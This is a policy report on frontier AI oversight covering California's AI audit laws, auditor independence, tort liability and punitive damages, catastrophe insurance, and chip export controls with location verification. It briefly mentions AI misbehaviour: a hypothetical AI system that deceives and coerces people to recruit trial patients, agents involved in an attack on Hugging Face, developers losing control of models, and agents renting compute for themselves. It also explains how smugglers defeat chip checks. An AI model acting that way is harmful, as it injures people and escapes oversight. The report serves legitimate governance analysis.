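Under the companion law, AB 1405, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a copy of the law, defines such an audit as a check of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This probably includes an audit of whether a developer follows its published safety framework under SB 53, but probably not a test that checks only whether a model can help build a weapon.

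AB 1405 has fairly detailed independence rules:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count as one.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a control that it designed for the company.
- Nobody conducting an audit may seek or accept a job with the company while the audit is under way.
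- Nobody may audit work for which they had material responsibility as the company's employee in the previous 12 months.

An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the audited company for a year after the audit, but the final law allows this. Accountants and accounting firms licensed in California may follow their profession's rules instead.

The auditor's report must describe each deficiency, suggest remedies where appropriate, and disclose any important gaps in what the auditor could see. HireVue's limited civil rights audit would have been less useful for marketing if its auditor had been held to these requirements. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. The agency may investigate after someone reports a violation, and may then remove the auditor from the register or refer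 it to the Attorney General.

SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier. Auditors, including universities and nonprofits, may apply for designation as IVOs by showing expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff and can reach conclusions free of control by the companies they assess. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. It must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and any changes to its funding or governance. The report need not include its audit findings.

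The fact that a company had an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from its AI. Mondaq calls the meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A judge might well have considered such an audit anyway, so the provision may add little. An audit could also hurt a developer that ignored a serious flaw the auditor found, because the injured person's lawyer would want the jury to see the report. A company with a weak safety programme may therefore prefer not to have an audit.

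### Executive Order N-9-26

Under Newsom's order of 18 September 2026, the agency must publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 required. The order also brings the register of auditors forward to 2027, although Mondaq gives the deadline as 1 May in one place and 1 December in another. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029, because the legislature set that date in the statute.

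The order also told the agency to consult national experts on stronger measures and report to the governor by 16 November 2026. They were to consider four ideas:

- placing IVOs inside frontier developers' offices
- having IVOs verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, which the government would verify
- wider incident reporting, to cover cases in which developers lose control of a model.

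The recommendations do not seem to have been published. The state has no criteria for designating IVOs yet, so developers cannot hire one, and there is no evidence of how the laws work in practice. If the experts do favour compulsory verification, Newsom would probably need a new statute.

### The law compared with the proposals

| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what counts as safe enough? | The government sets outcomes | Private bodies set standards under government oversight | Neither law sets an outcome; auditors use recognised standards where these exist |
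| Who approves the private bodies? | The government licenses them | The government authorises them | The state registers auditors and designates IVOs |
| Must developers hire one? | Yes | No | No |
| What can the private body do? | Make rules, monitor and fine | Grant or refuse certification | Report to the company |
| Why would a developer take part? | The law requires it | Protection from suits over misuse | Possible help in court and with its reputation |
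| How does the government check the private bodies? | It measures outcomes and audits their work | It oversees them and can withdraw approval | It reviews IVOs' applications and may investigate complaints |
| Who pays the private body? | The developer | The developer | The developer |

California has adopted little of the proposal for licensed private regulators beyond the approval of private bodies. SB 813 prepares for third-party evaluation by identifying who is qualified to do it. That description is more accurate than the one from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which says SB 813 puts into law the recommendation on third-party evaluation from the governor's expert panel.

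That preparation may still prove valuable. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* suggested that voluntary industry efforts could come first, followed by government oversight. If California later makes audits compulsory, it will already have a register, independence rules and perhaps some experienced auditors. Illinois, unlike California, has already enacted a duty to buy an audit.

### When a company chooses and pays its judge

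All three designs have the developer select and pay the body that assesses it. Clark and Hadfield warned of this danger in 2019, citing credit rating agencies. These agencies, such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's, judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors paid for the ratings until around 1970, when the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds.

Regulators had meanwhile written ratings into their rules, so that many banks and funds could hold certain bonds only if a recognised agency rated them highly. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argues that the agencies were therefore selling access to those buyers, which he calls a "regulatory license", and that this access kept its value even when the ratings were inaccurate. The results became clear in the 2008 financial crisis. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in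 2006, according to the official American inquiry.

Competition may have made ratings worse. In a 2011 paper, the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn reported that as a third agency, Fitch, took corporate bond business from the two leaders, the leaders' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. This raises doubts about any plan that relies on competing assessors, though it fits Hadfield and Clark's view that assessors should not compete on quality. Under their proposal, the government would measure outcomes and revoke licences. American regulators had recognised rating agencies for decades without doing much to measure their results or revoke their recognition, and a 2006 law that gave regulators more oversight powers also barred them from regulating the substance of ratings. California's scheme looks more like the pre-crisis rating system than a regulatory market, except that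 it does not force anyone to buy an assessment.

The agencies also made honest mistakes about house prices, which are hard to separate from the effects of who paid them. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much clearer evidence. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The auditors already needed official approval, but each factory chose and paid its own.

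Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years. In results they published in 2013, they describe how they randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. In one group, 240 factories kept the old system. The other 233 got a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
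- Independent engineers measured the pollution again at a random sample of factories.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports matched those measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particulate air pollution, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time and reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better people. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest ones.

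The trial tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. It does show that official approval of auditors, which is the main thing California's laws provide, was not enough to make them honest.

| Reform in Gujarat | Did California adopt it? |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | No, the company chooses |
| A fixed fee from a central fund | No, the company pays, though an IVO's fee may not depend on the result |
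| Independent checks on a random sample | No, the agency may investigate complaints |
| Higher pay for accurate reports | No |

California's ban on fees that depend on audit results removes only the most direct incentive for leniency. An auditor whose fee is guaranteed this year still has a reason to be lenient if it hopes for next year's contract. The state's other independence rules cover conflicts such as auditing one's own work, but not this one.

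Some of the reforms are harder to apply to frontier AI than to factory pollution. Checking an auditor's work is harder because two competent auditors may disagree about whether a developer's safety procedures are adequate, whereas an engineer can check a pollution reading by putting a second probe in the chimney. The state could still have someone repeat a sample of an auditor's tests on the same version of a model, or review the same records. Random assignment needs several auditors capable of assessing any frontier developer, and there may not be enough of them yet. A central fund is easier, because a handful of developers could pay into it in proportion to their size.

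In 2010, the United States Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to complex securities, but the final law ordered a study instead, and regulators never set up an assignment system.

Gujarat's factories also had a reason to respond to honest audits, because the regulator received the reports and could shut a factory down. In California, even an honest report may go only to the company that paid for it. The agency can write further rules for registered auditors and might be able to use them to introduce random checks. Assigning auditors, paying them from a common fund or making developers submit their reports would probably require another statute.

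## Liability and insurance designed for catastrophic risk

The threat of a lawsuit can give a developer a reason to fix the problems its auditor finds when it would otherwise lose nothing by ignoring them. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will keep spending on safety as long as each extra dollar saves it more than a dollar in expected damages, and it can choose the precautions itself. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, considers this the main advantage of liability. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he argues that governments do not know how to make frontier models safe and should therefore put the burden of finding out on developers.

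Under current American law, victims usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take a reasonable precaution. That is difficult when nobody knows which precaution would have worked. In negligence cases, courts also rarely ask whether the activity itself was worth the risk. They will consider whether a driver was speeding, but not whether the trip justified the danger to pedestrians. Weil would make frontier developers strictly liable, so that they paid for harm however careful they had been. Courts already apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. He thinks judges could add frontier AI to the list without radically changing the law, but he does not expect them to.

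### Losses that no company can pay

Even strict liability works badly for the largest losses. Suppose that a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is

$10 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $10 billion a year.

If the developer could pay at most $500 billion before going bankrupt, it would expect to lose only

$500 billion ÷ 1,000 = $0.5 billion a year.

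Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk. It would save society $5 billion a year but save the developer only $0.25 billion, so a developer that cared only about money would not buy it. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof" because it would never pay the full damages a court could award. In the worst cases, such as human extinction or the collapse of the legal system, there would be no court to award damages.

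### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes collecting the missing money earlier, by adding punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's own loss) in smaller accidents that could have gone much worse. In his example, an AI system has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people, some of whom fall ill and sue. The harm is modest, but the developer could not have been confident that a system willing to do this would do so little damage.

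In the example above, the developer escapes $9.5 billion of the $10 billion expected loss each year. If revealing accidents have a 10% yearly chance, each must carry punitive damages of

$9.5 billion ÷ 0.10 = $95 billion.

The developer would then expect to pay the full $10 billion a year, and the safety measure would be worth buying.

Several victims may sue over one accident, and some accidents reveal more than others. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for dividing the money:

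one victim's punitive damages = uninsurable risk × (victim's loss ÷ total expected compensable loss) × relative elasticity

Elasticity measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when precautions reduce a given kind of accident. If precautions that halve the accidents also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. The formula divides this number by the average for all the accidents the system might cause, so deception by an AI agent would lead to far higher punitive damages than a billing error.

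Suppose that each accident injures 100 people, who lose $1 million each, and that all the accidents have average elasticity. The expected compensable loss is 10% of $100 million, or $10 million a year. Each victim receives $9.5 billion × ($1 million ÷ $10 million) = $950 million, so the 100 victims together receive $95 billion.

This result holds only if the jury estimates how likely the accident was, as well as how much damage it did. Weil suggests that estimating the compensable loss is mostly a matter of adding up the harm the system actually did. But a jury that used the actual $100 million in the formula would award only $9.5 billion in total. An accident happens in only one year in ten, so the developer would expect to pay $0.95 billion a year in punitive damages, a tenth of what the plan needs.

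The plan also works only if near misses are fairly common. If the yearly chance of one were only 1%, each award would have to be $950 billion, almost twice what the developer could pay. Weil concedes that some kinds of catastrophe may give no warning and would need other policies. He adds that developers need only expect near misses, and that a strong enough deterrent might prevent any from happening.

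Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and replies that the formula should weight elasticity heavily. That helps if experts can estimate elasticity, which nobody has yet done for an AI system in court.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face resembles the accidents Weil has in mind. A jury applying the formula would have to decide how likely OpenAI's agents were to do something far worse.

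### What American courts would allow

In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned a punitive damages award of $145 million in a case with $1 million in compensatory damages. It said that "few awards exceeding a single-digit ratio" of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy constitutional due process. Lower courts seem to have followed the ruling. *Shifting the Fat-Tailed Distribution of Blockbuster Punitive Damages Awards* finds that it reduced very large awards and made ratios above single digits less likely.

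The ratio of punitive damages to compensation in the worked example is 950 to 1. If the courts allowed no more than 9 to 1, an accident with $100 million in compensation could carry $900 million in punitive damages. If the accident has a 10% chance of happening each year, that adds $90 million to the developer's expected costs, or about 1% of the missing $9.5 billion.

Weil has some support in an older decision, *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all the potential victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside any lawsuit over a near miss.

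State law is a further obstacle, because it generally requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages. State legislatures could drop this requirement. Weil also argues that a statute warning developers of the penalty might satisfy the Supreme Court's concern about fair notice. He may be right, but the Court in State Farm also objected to grossly excessive awards, and a warning would not address that objection.

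Even if judges allowed the awards, juries would have to estimate the catastrophic risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before release. Weil suggests that evaluators estimate whether a model could cause each kind of disaster and how likely it would be to do so, then add up the results. In the example, a jury would award $9.5 billion for each accident if it put the risk at 1 in 10,000, and $950 billion if it put the risk at 1 in 100.

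Weil replies that juries only have to be right on average. But bankruptcy keeps their errors from balancing out, because a developer benefits fully when a jury sets the risk too low but never pays more than it owns when a jury sets the risk too high. Cristian Trout, a researcher who favours insurance, adds in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that a developer facing such an unpredictable penalty may find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good engineering.

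Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability as a way to fill gaps until regulators can act. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. The constitutional limits support the first view for now, at least in the United States. Strict liability for ordinary damages faces no comparable barrier, but it does little to fill the gap for the worst risks.

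### Compulsory insurance and nuclear power

Liability cannot deter a developer that believes its model is harmless. Weil would therefore also require insurance, so that the developer had to persuade a more cautious insurer. A regulator might decide how much cover a model needs and leave insurers to decide whether to provide it. By February 2026, he wanted the required cover to rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026). The insurance requirement may conflict with his use of punitive damages, because some states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay them, so insurers there would have no reason to charge for the risk of a $95 billion award.

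Nuclear power is the usual precedent for compulsory catastrophe insurance. In 1957, private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover per reactor, and companies would not build reactors without protection from larger claims. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to buy the private cover, added $500 million of government cover and capped liability at the total. In 1975, Congress began replacing the government's share with money from the industry.

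*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the modern scheme as three layers:

- Private insurers cover the first $500 million or so.
- All the reactor operators together cover about the next $13 billion. They pay only after an accident, whoever caused it.
- The government takes the rest. More exactly, the operators owe nothing further, and Congress has promised to consider how to compensate the remaining victims.

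If an accident cost $10 billion, the private insurers would pay $0.5 billion and the operators $9.5 billion. If it cost $50 billion, those two layers would cover $13.5 billion, and the victims would depend on Congress for the other $36.5 billion. Europe uses a similar structure on a smaller scale. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists minimums of €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from governments jointly.

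The pooled layer gives every operator a reason to care about the others' safety. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, reports that American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the first layer, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and make recommendations to operators. The industry also runs its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. After one utility ignored its warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

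This is good evidence that an industry can police itself when each company depends on the rest. It is weaker evidence for insurance, since American nuclear plants also have federal inspectors on site. The scheme has also never been tested by a catastrophe. Claims and legal costs from the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 came to roughly $71 million, which the private insurers could pay alone.

### Trout's plan for frontier AI

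Trout would apply much of this to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute would define them by criteria such as the size of the loss, the type of failure or damage to essential infrastructure. The developer would be strictly liable up to a cap. It would also be exclusively liable, so victims could not sue the chip supplier or the business using the model, and insurers would not have to hold money against several policies for the same event.

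In 2024, Trout argued for compulsory insurance mainly because developers could not pay for a catastrophe. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), he now thinks the race for market share and founders' overconfidence distort decisions more than the prospect of bankruptcy does. He estimates that even the largest companies can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, and that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a claim of that size themselves. Smaller developers probably could not. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, but says it did not fund the research.

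He argues that the design of a mandate matters more than whether one exists:

| | The mandate Trout warns against | The mandate he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses using AI | A few frontier developers |
| Which harms | Many kinds, mostly small | Named catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add them | None for the named risks |
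| Insuring through a subsidiary | Allowed | Banned |
| Likely insurer | Several competing firms | One specialist, preferably owned by the developers |

The ban on subsidiaries matters because large companies often own a "captive" insurer that covers only them. Using a captive would technically meet the mandate without involving an insurer more cautious than the company itself.

Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. He expects the ordinary market to fail beyond about $500 million. He would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make insurance companies set up a joint pool if the developers did not. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and would keep the benefits of any safety research it paid for. Trout says a mutual needs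 strict liability to work well. Under negligence law, courts judge a company against common industry practice, so a single insurer could reduce its payouts by keeping that practice lax.

Such an insurer would have to estimate whether a model can cause a given disaster, how often it or its users would try, whether the safeguards would hold, how many customers one failure would affect, and what a court would make the developer pay. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) uses criteria for insurability derived from Baruch Berliner's 1982 work, including random losses, a bounded maximum loss, and little difference between what the insurer and the insured know. Frontier AI does poorly on all three because attackers choose when to strike, nobody knows the largest possible loss, and the developer knows far more about the model than the insurer does.

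Insurance also leaves most of the original gap open. In the worked example, a policy that pays $20 billion if the 1-in-1,000 catastrophe happens has an expected cost of $20 million a year, compared with an expected loss to society of $10 billion. The insurer pays the same $20 billion whether the disaster costs $30 billion or $10 trillion, so it has no financial reason to limit damage beyond that amount. Trout answers that precautions against smaller catastrophes should also reduce the largest ones. If so, the case for compulsory insurance depends on what insurers make developers do, because the premium alone is much too small to close the gap.

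### What insurers sold in 2025 and 2026

Insurers have so far mainly acted to limit their exposure to AI losses. Many older business policies do not mention AI, so they may cover these losses "silently". Trout reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the kinds of AI losses already seen, such as those from hallucinated answers. But these policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

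In late 2025, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, for use from January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. In October, the newspaper had reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources said this was too high. Even $300 million is only 1.5% of the cover that Trout thinks a large company could buy for all its risks.

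Specialist policies have also appeared. In April 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when AI tools perform badly. Trout's employer launched that July with a plan to combine insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. These products mostly cover faults that already drive away a developer's customers, and Trout expects insurance to improve safety least for such faults.

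No government appears to have required frontier developers to insure against catastrophe. The European Parliament came closest in October 2020, when it asked for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation for death or injury capped at €2 million. The European Commission left the requirement out of the liability directive it proposed in 2022 and abandoned the directive in 2025. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires insurance. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends requiring insurance for certain AI applications, along with strict liability for some harms and expanded punitive damages.

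### Who pays when the model fails everywhere

Insurers depend on losses that happen separately. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million claim. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year, and if the claims are independent it will seldom pay more than $200 million. If all 1,000 businesses use the same model and one flaw would make them fail together, the expected payment is still $100 million, but the insurer now has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion at once.

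A pool of developers is a limited remedy because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with the more than 90 American reactors that share the cost of a nuclear accident. If six developers pledged $20 billion each, they would cover $120 billion, or 1.2% of the losses from the catastrophe in the example. The disaster might also frighten investors away from the whole industry just when the developers had to pay.

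*Underwriting the Agent Economy* would have the government cover losses above the private layers, in return for security and transparency requirements or a share of the premiums. One objection is that taxpayers would bear the losses while private companies kept the profits. Supporters reply that governments rescue disaster victims anyway, so they may as well set conditions and collect a fee beforehand. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns that, in practice, the parties may dispute what counts as an "AI incident" that the scheme covers.

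The lack of past claims is a more basic difficulty. Trout replies that insurers can work from engineering models of how failures happen, as nuclear insurers do, and points to cyber insurance. In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums. This shows that insurers charged enough to stay in business, but it doesn't show that they made their customers safer. Trout also discusses two critics, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. He accepts that prices may reflect little more than a company's size and industry, but thinks even crude prices would discourage developers from releasing models too quickly. He also thinks insurers could refuse to cover companies that lack particular safeguards.

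Some victims would have no solvent defendant to sue, such as when the attacker is anonymous and the developer was a small company that has closed. Requiring insurance before release solves this for developers within a government's reach, but not for a foreign developer whose model anyone can download. A public fund could still compensate those victims. The American oil spill fund, for example, collects a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, but Trout points out that a flat tax gives a careful company no advantage over a careless one.

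The cap on liability draws the strongest criticism because it can subsidise the risk that the scheme is meant to reduce. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the cap was worth about $600,000 per reactor per year to the nuclear industry, while the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell had estimated more than $20 million in 1990. Trout defends a cap for AI by arguing that bankruptcy limits liability anyway. He would set it well above what developers could pay, but suggests that raising it far beyond $200 billion would make them do less business without making them more careful.

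That figure is now far out of date. OpenAI was worth $300 billion in March 2025, and by September 2026 it was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A valuation is not cash and would fall after a disaster. But if a developer could pay $500 billion, as in the example, a $200 billion cap would cut its expected loss from $0.5 billion to $0.2 billion a year, so it would take less care than with no cap. A legislature that wanted a cap would have to tie it to the developer's size and revise it often.

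For the remaining, uninsurable risk, Trout proposes a compulsory government programme that charges developers a fee for each training run. In the worked example, the fees would have to total $9.5 billion a year. Officials would estimate the risk by surveying developers and independent experts with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays people more when their answers turn out to be more common than the group had predicted. Under certain conditions, this makes honesty the most profitable strategy. Developers would still gain from understating the danger, so Trout would consider ignoring each company's own answers when setting its fee.

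Since no government could pay claims after human extinction, the fee works as a tax on risk. Weil supports such taxes for carbon emissions, where every ton does the same damage, but he thinks nobody can yet measure how dangerous a model is before release. Trout would base the fee on training compute, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. He criticises the old nuclear indemnity fees because they depended only on a reactor's power output and gave operators no reason to run it more safely. A fee based mainly on compute would have the same fault unless the experts could also judge each developer's safeguards.

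## Regulating through chips and computing power

To charge a fee based on training compute, as Trout proposes, officials would need to know how much compute each developer uses. They can find this out more easily than most facts about AI, because compute comes from physical chips, which officials can count and which can be in only one place at a time. A model's weights are easy to copy, but a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months.

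The chips also come from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips sold outside China, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them. Caputo points out that regulators could track scarce resources like these to focus on a few large companies and leave ordinary users alone. A data centre full of advanced chips is the closest equivalent to the enrichment plant that Koonin found missing, but an inspector outside it cannot tell what the chips are computing.

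### Export licences and their limits

Export control is the familiar tool, and since October 2022 companies have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The exporter tells the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, who the buyer is and what the chips are for, and BIS approves or refuses the sale. A company that ships without permission risks fines or prosecution. The president can also loosen the controls. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the Trump administration decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, with 25% going to the government. A House committee responded by voting 42 to 2 for a bill that would ban sales above a set performance level and let Congress block individual licences.

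An export licence covers a sale, and the government loses most of its control over the chips afterwards. Egan and Heim (2023) write in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that exporters cannot take chips back or control what the buyer does with them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a typical smuggling case, in which a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. It cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China this way in three months. Nvidia is not responsible for what a reseller does unless it knew the chips were being diverted. However, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a company must investigate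 warning signs and may not deliberately avoid learning about them.

Chinese companies could also rent chips without importing any. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China but did not specify whether this included renting. Data centres in Southeast Asia bought large numbers of chips and sold computing time to Chinese customers.

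BIS addressed this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's estimate that this threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

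If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a plausible rate for training, 750 of them could perform in a year

750 × (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × (3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds) ≈ 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

That is just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a tenth of California's threshold for frontier models. A Chinese developer that wanted to train a frontier model in a few months would therefore need far more chips than the rule allows without a licence. It could try renting 700 chips at each of ten sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the chips in "linked" data centres that share work, which should cover a single training run spread across the sites. But someone would have to notice the link, and a company that wanted only to run finished models might not need to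 link its sites.

The rule also makes suppliers check their customers' customers. A supplier must keep records of the data centre's own checks, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if the data centre withholds this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a banned use. A data centre that starts renting too much computing power to a restricted company after buying the chips must get a licence itself. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one or "face future export restrictions", in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

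BIS's authority over remote access is as doubtful for this rule as it was for the June letter to Anthropic, although BIS calls the rule a logical extension of existing controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to grant that authority, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

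Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, can cut off a customer at any time. Egan and Heim proposed using this in 2023, in a scheme borrowed from the "know-your-customer" rules that make banks identify their clients and report suspicious activity. It would work as follows:

1. The government sets a compute threshold high enough to cover only frontier models, and revises it regularly.
2. The provider works out each customer's total from the hours of chip time on its bills.
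3. Before a customer reaches the threshold, the provider verifies its identity, its directors and the people who ultimately own it, and asks in general terms what the computing is for.
4. The provider reports customers that match a "high-risk" profile to the Commerce Department. Possible warning signs include unclear funding and a request for much more compute than today's leading models need.
5. The government can order the provider to refuse or cut off a customer.

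These checks could also make it harder for an AI agent to rent computers for itself, because the customer would have to be a real legal entity.

Banking shows that such a scheme needs enforcement. Regulators did not enforce the American reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply. But customers also became more evasive, splitting sums above the $10,000 daily reporting threshold across days or accounts, a practice known as "structuring". A developer might similarly divide a training project among several cloud companies. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to detect this, though the providers would need guidance on sharing it without breaking antitrust law.

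Financial institutions worldwide spent an estimated $274 billion in 2022 on checking customers and other work against financial crime. Similar checks by cloud providers should cost far less, since only a handful of customers would use enough computing power to reach the threshold. But the threshold would also exclude smaller models that are dangerous in a particular field, such as those that help design toxic chemicals.

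A larger gap is that some of the most important developers, including Google and Meta, own much of the computing power they use. A rule for cloud providers would not cover them unless they also had to report on themselves. Egan and Heim raise the possibility of self-reporting but leave the details to later research.

The United States has not adopted the scheme. *Mapping AI Policy* notes that President Biden's order, since revoked, included customer checks for cloud providers. The November 2026 rule brings back part of the idea for a narrower purpose. It requires data centres to find out whether a customer is Chinese, but cloud providers still don't have to tell the government when a customer based in London or San Francisco trains a frontier model.

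### Registering chips and checking their location

A chip registry would work like a land registry. BIS would record each exported chip's serial number, owner and approved location, and owners would report any sale or move. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using the registry to select chips at random and order their owners to deliver them to the nearest American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. An owner whose chips were in China would struggle to meet the deadline, and missing it would lead to an investigation or an inspection. Data centres already replace faulty chips (about nine in every 2,000 each year, in one study), so an occasional request should not disrupt them much.

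Inspecting data centres in person is an older method, but smugglers can prepare for a visit. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The prosecutors allege that the men filled a facility with non-working replica servers with the right labels and serial numbers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

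A replica cannot answer a cryptographic challenge. Recent AI chips contain a secret key that they can use to prove their identity, and this makes it possible to check a chip's location remotely. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

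maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip delay ÷ 2

Suppose a company has permission to use a chip in Kuala Lumpur. A server in Singapore, about 300 km away, sends the chip a message and receives a reply 8 milliseconds later. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so the chip is at most 200 × 8 ÷ 2 = 800 km from Singapore. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. Radio signals are faster, at about 300 km per millisecond, but even at that speed the chip could be at most 1,200 km away, which still rules out China.

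The owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A quick reply therefore shows that the chip is nearby, while a slow one could mean a distant chip or a congested network. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), which is about websites, cites research finding that the local networks at each end of a connection add around 5 milliseconds. At fibre speed, with that delay, a chip next door to the server could seem to be 500 km away. Officials can locate a chip more precisely by placing servers close to the approved sites. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes combining the distances from several servers to estimate a location.

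A smuggler can exploit any allowance that officials make for slow networks. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes running the check through mobile phone networks, considers a smuggler who connects a distant chip by a fast private cable to a phone mast in an approved country. If honest chips can reply in 8 milliseconds but officials accept anything under 20, the smuggler can hide

200 × (20 − 8) ÷ 2 = 1,200 km

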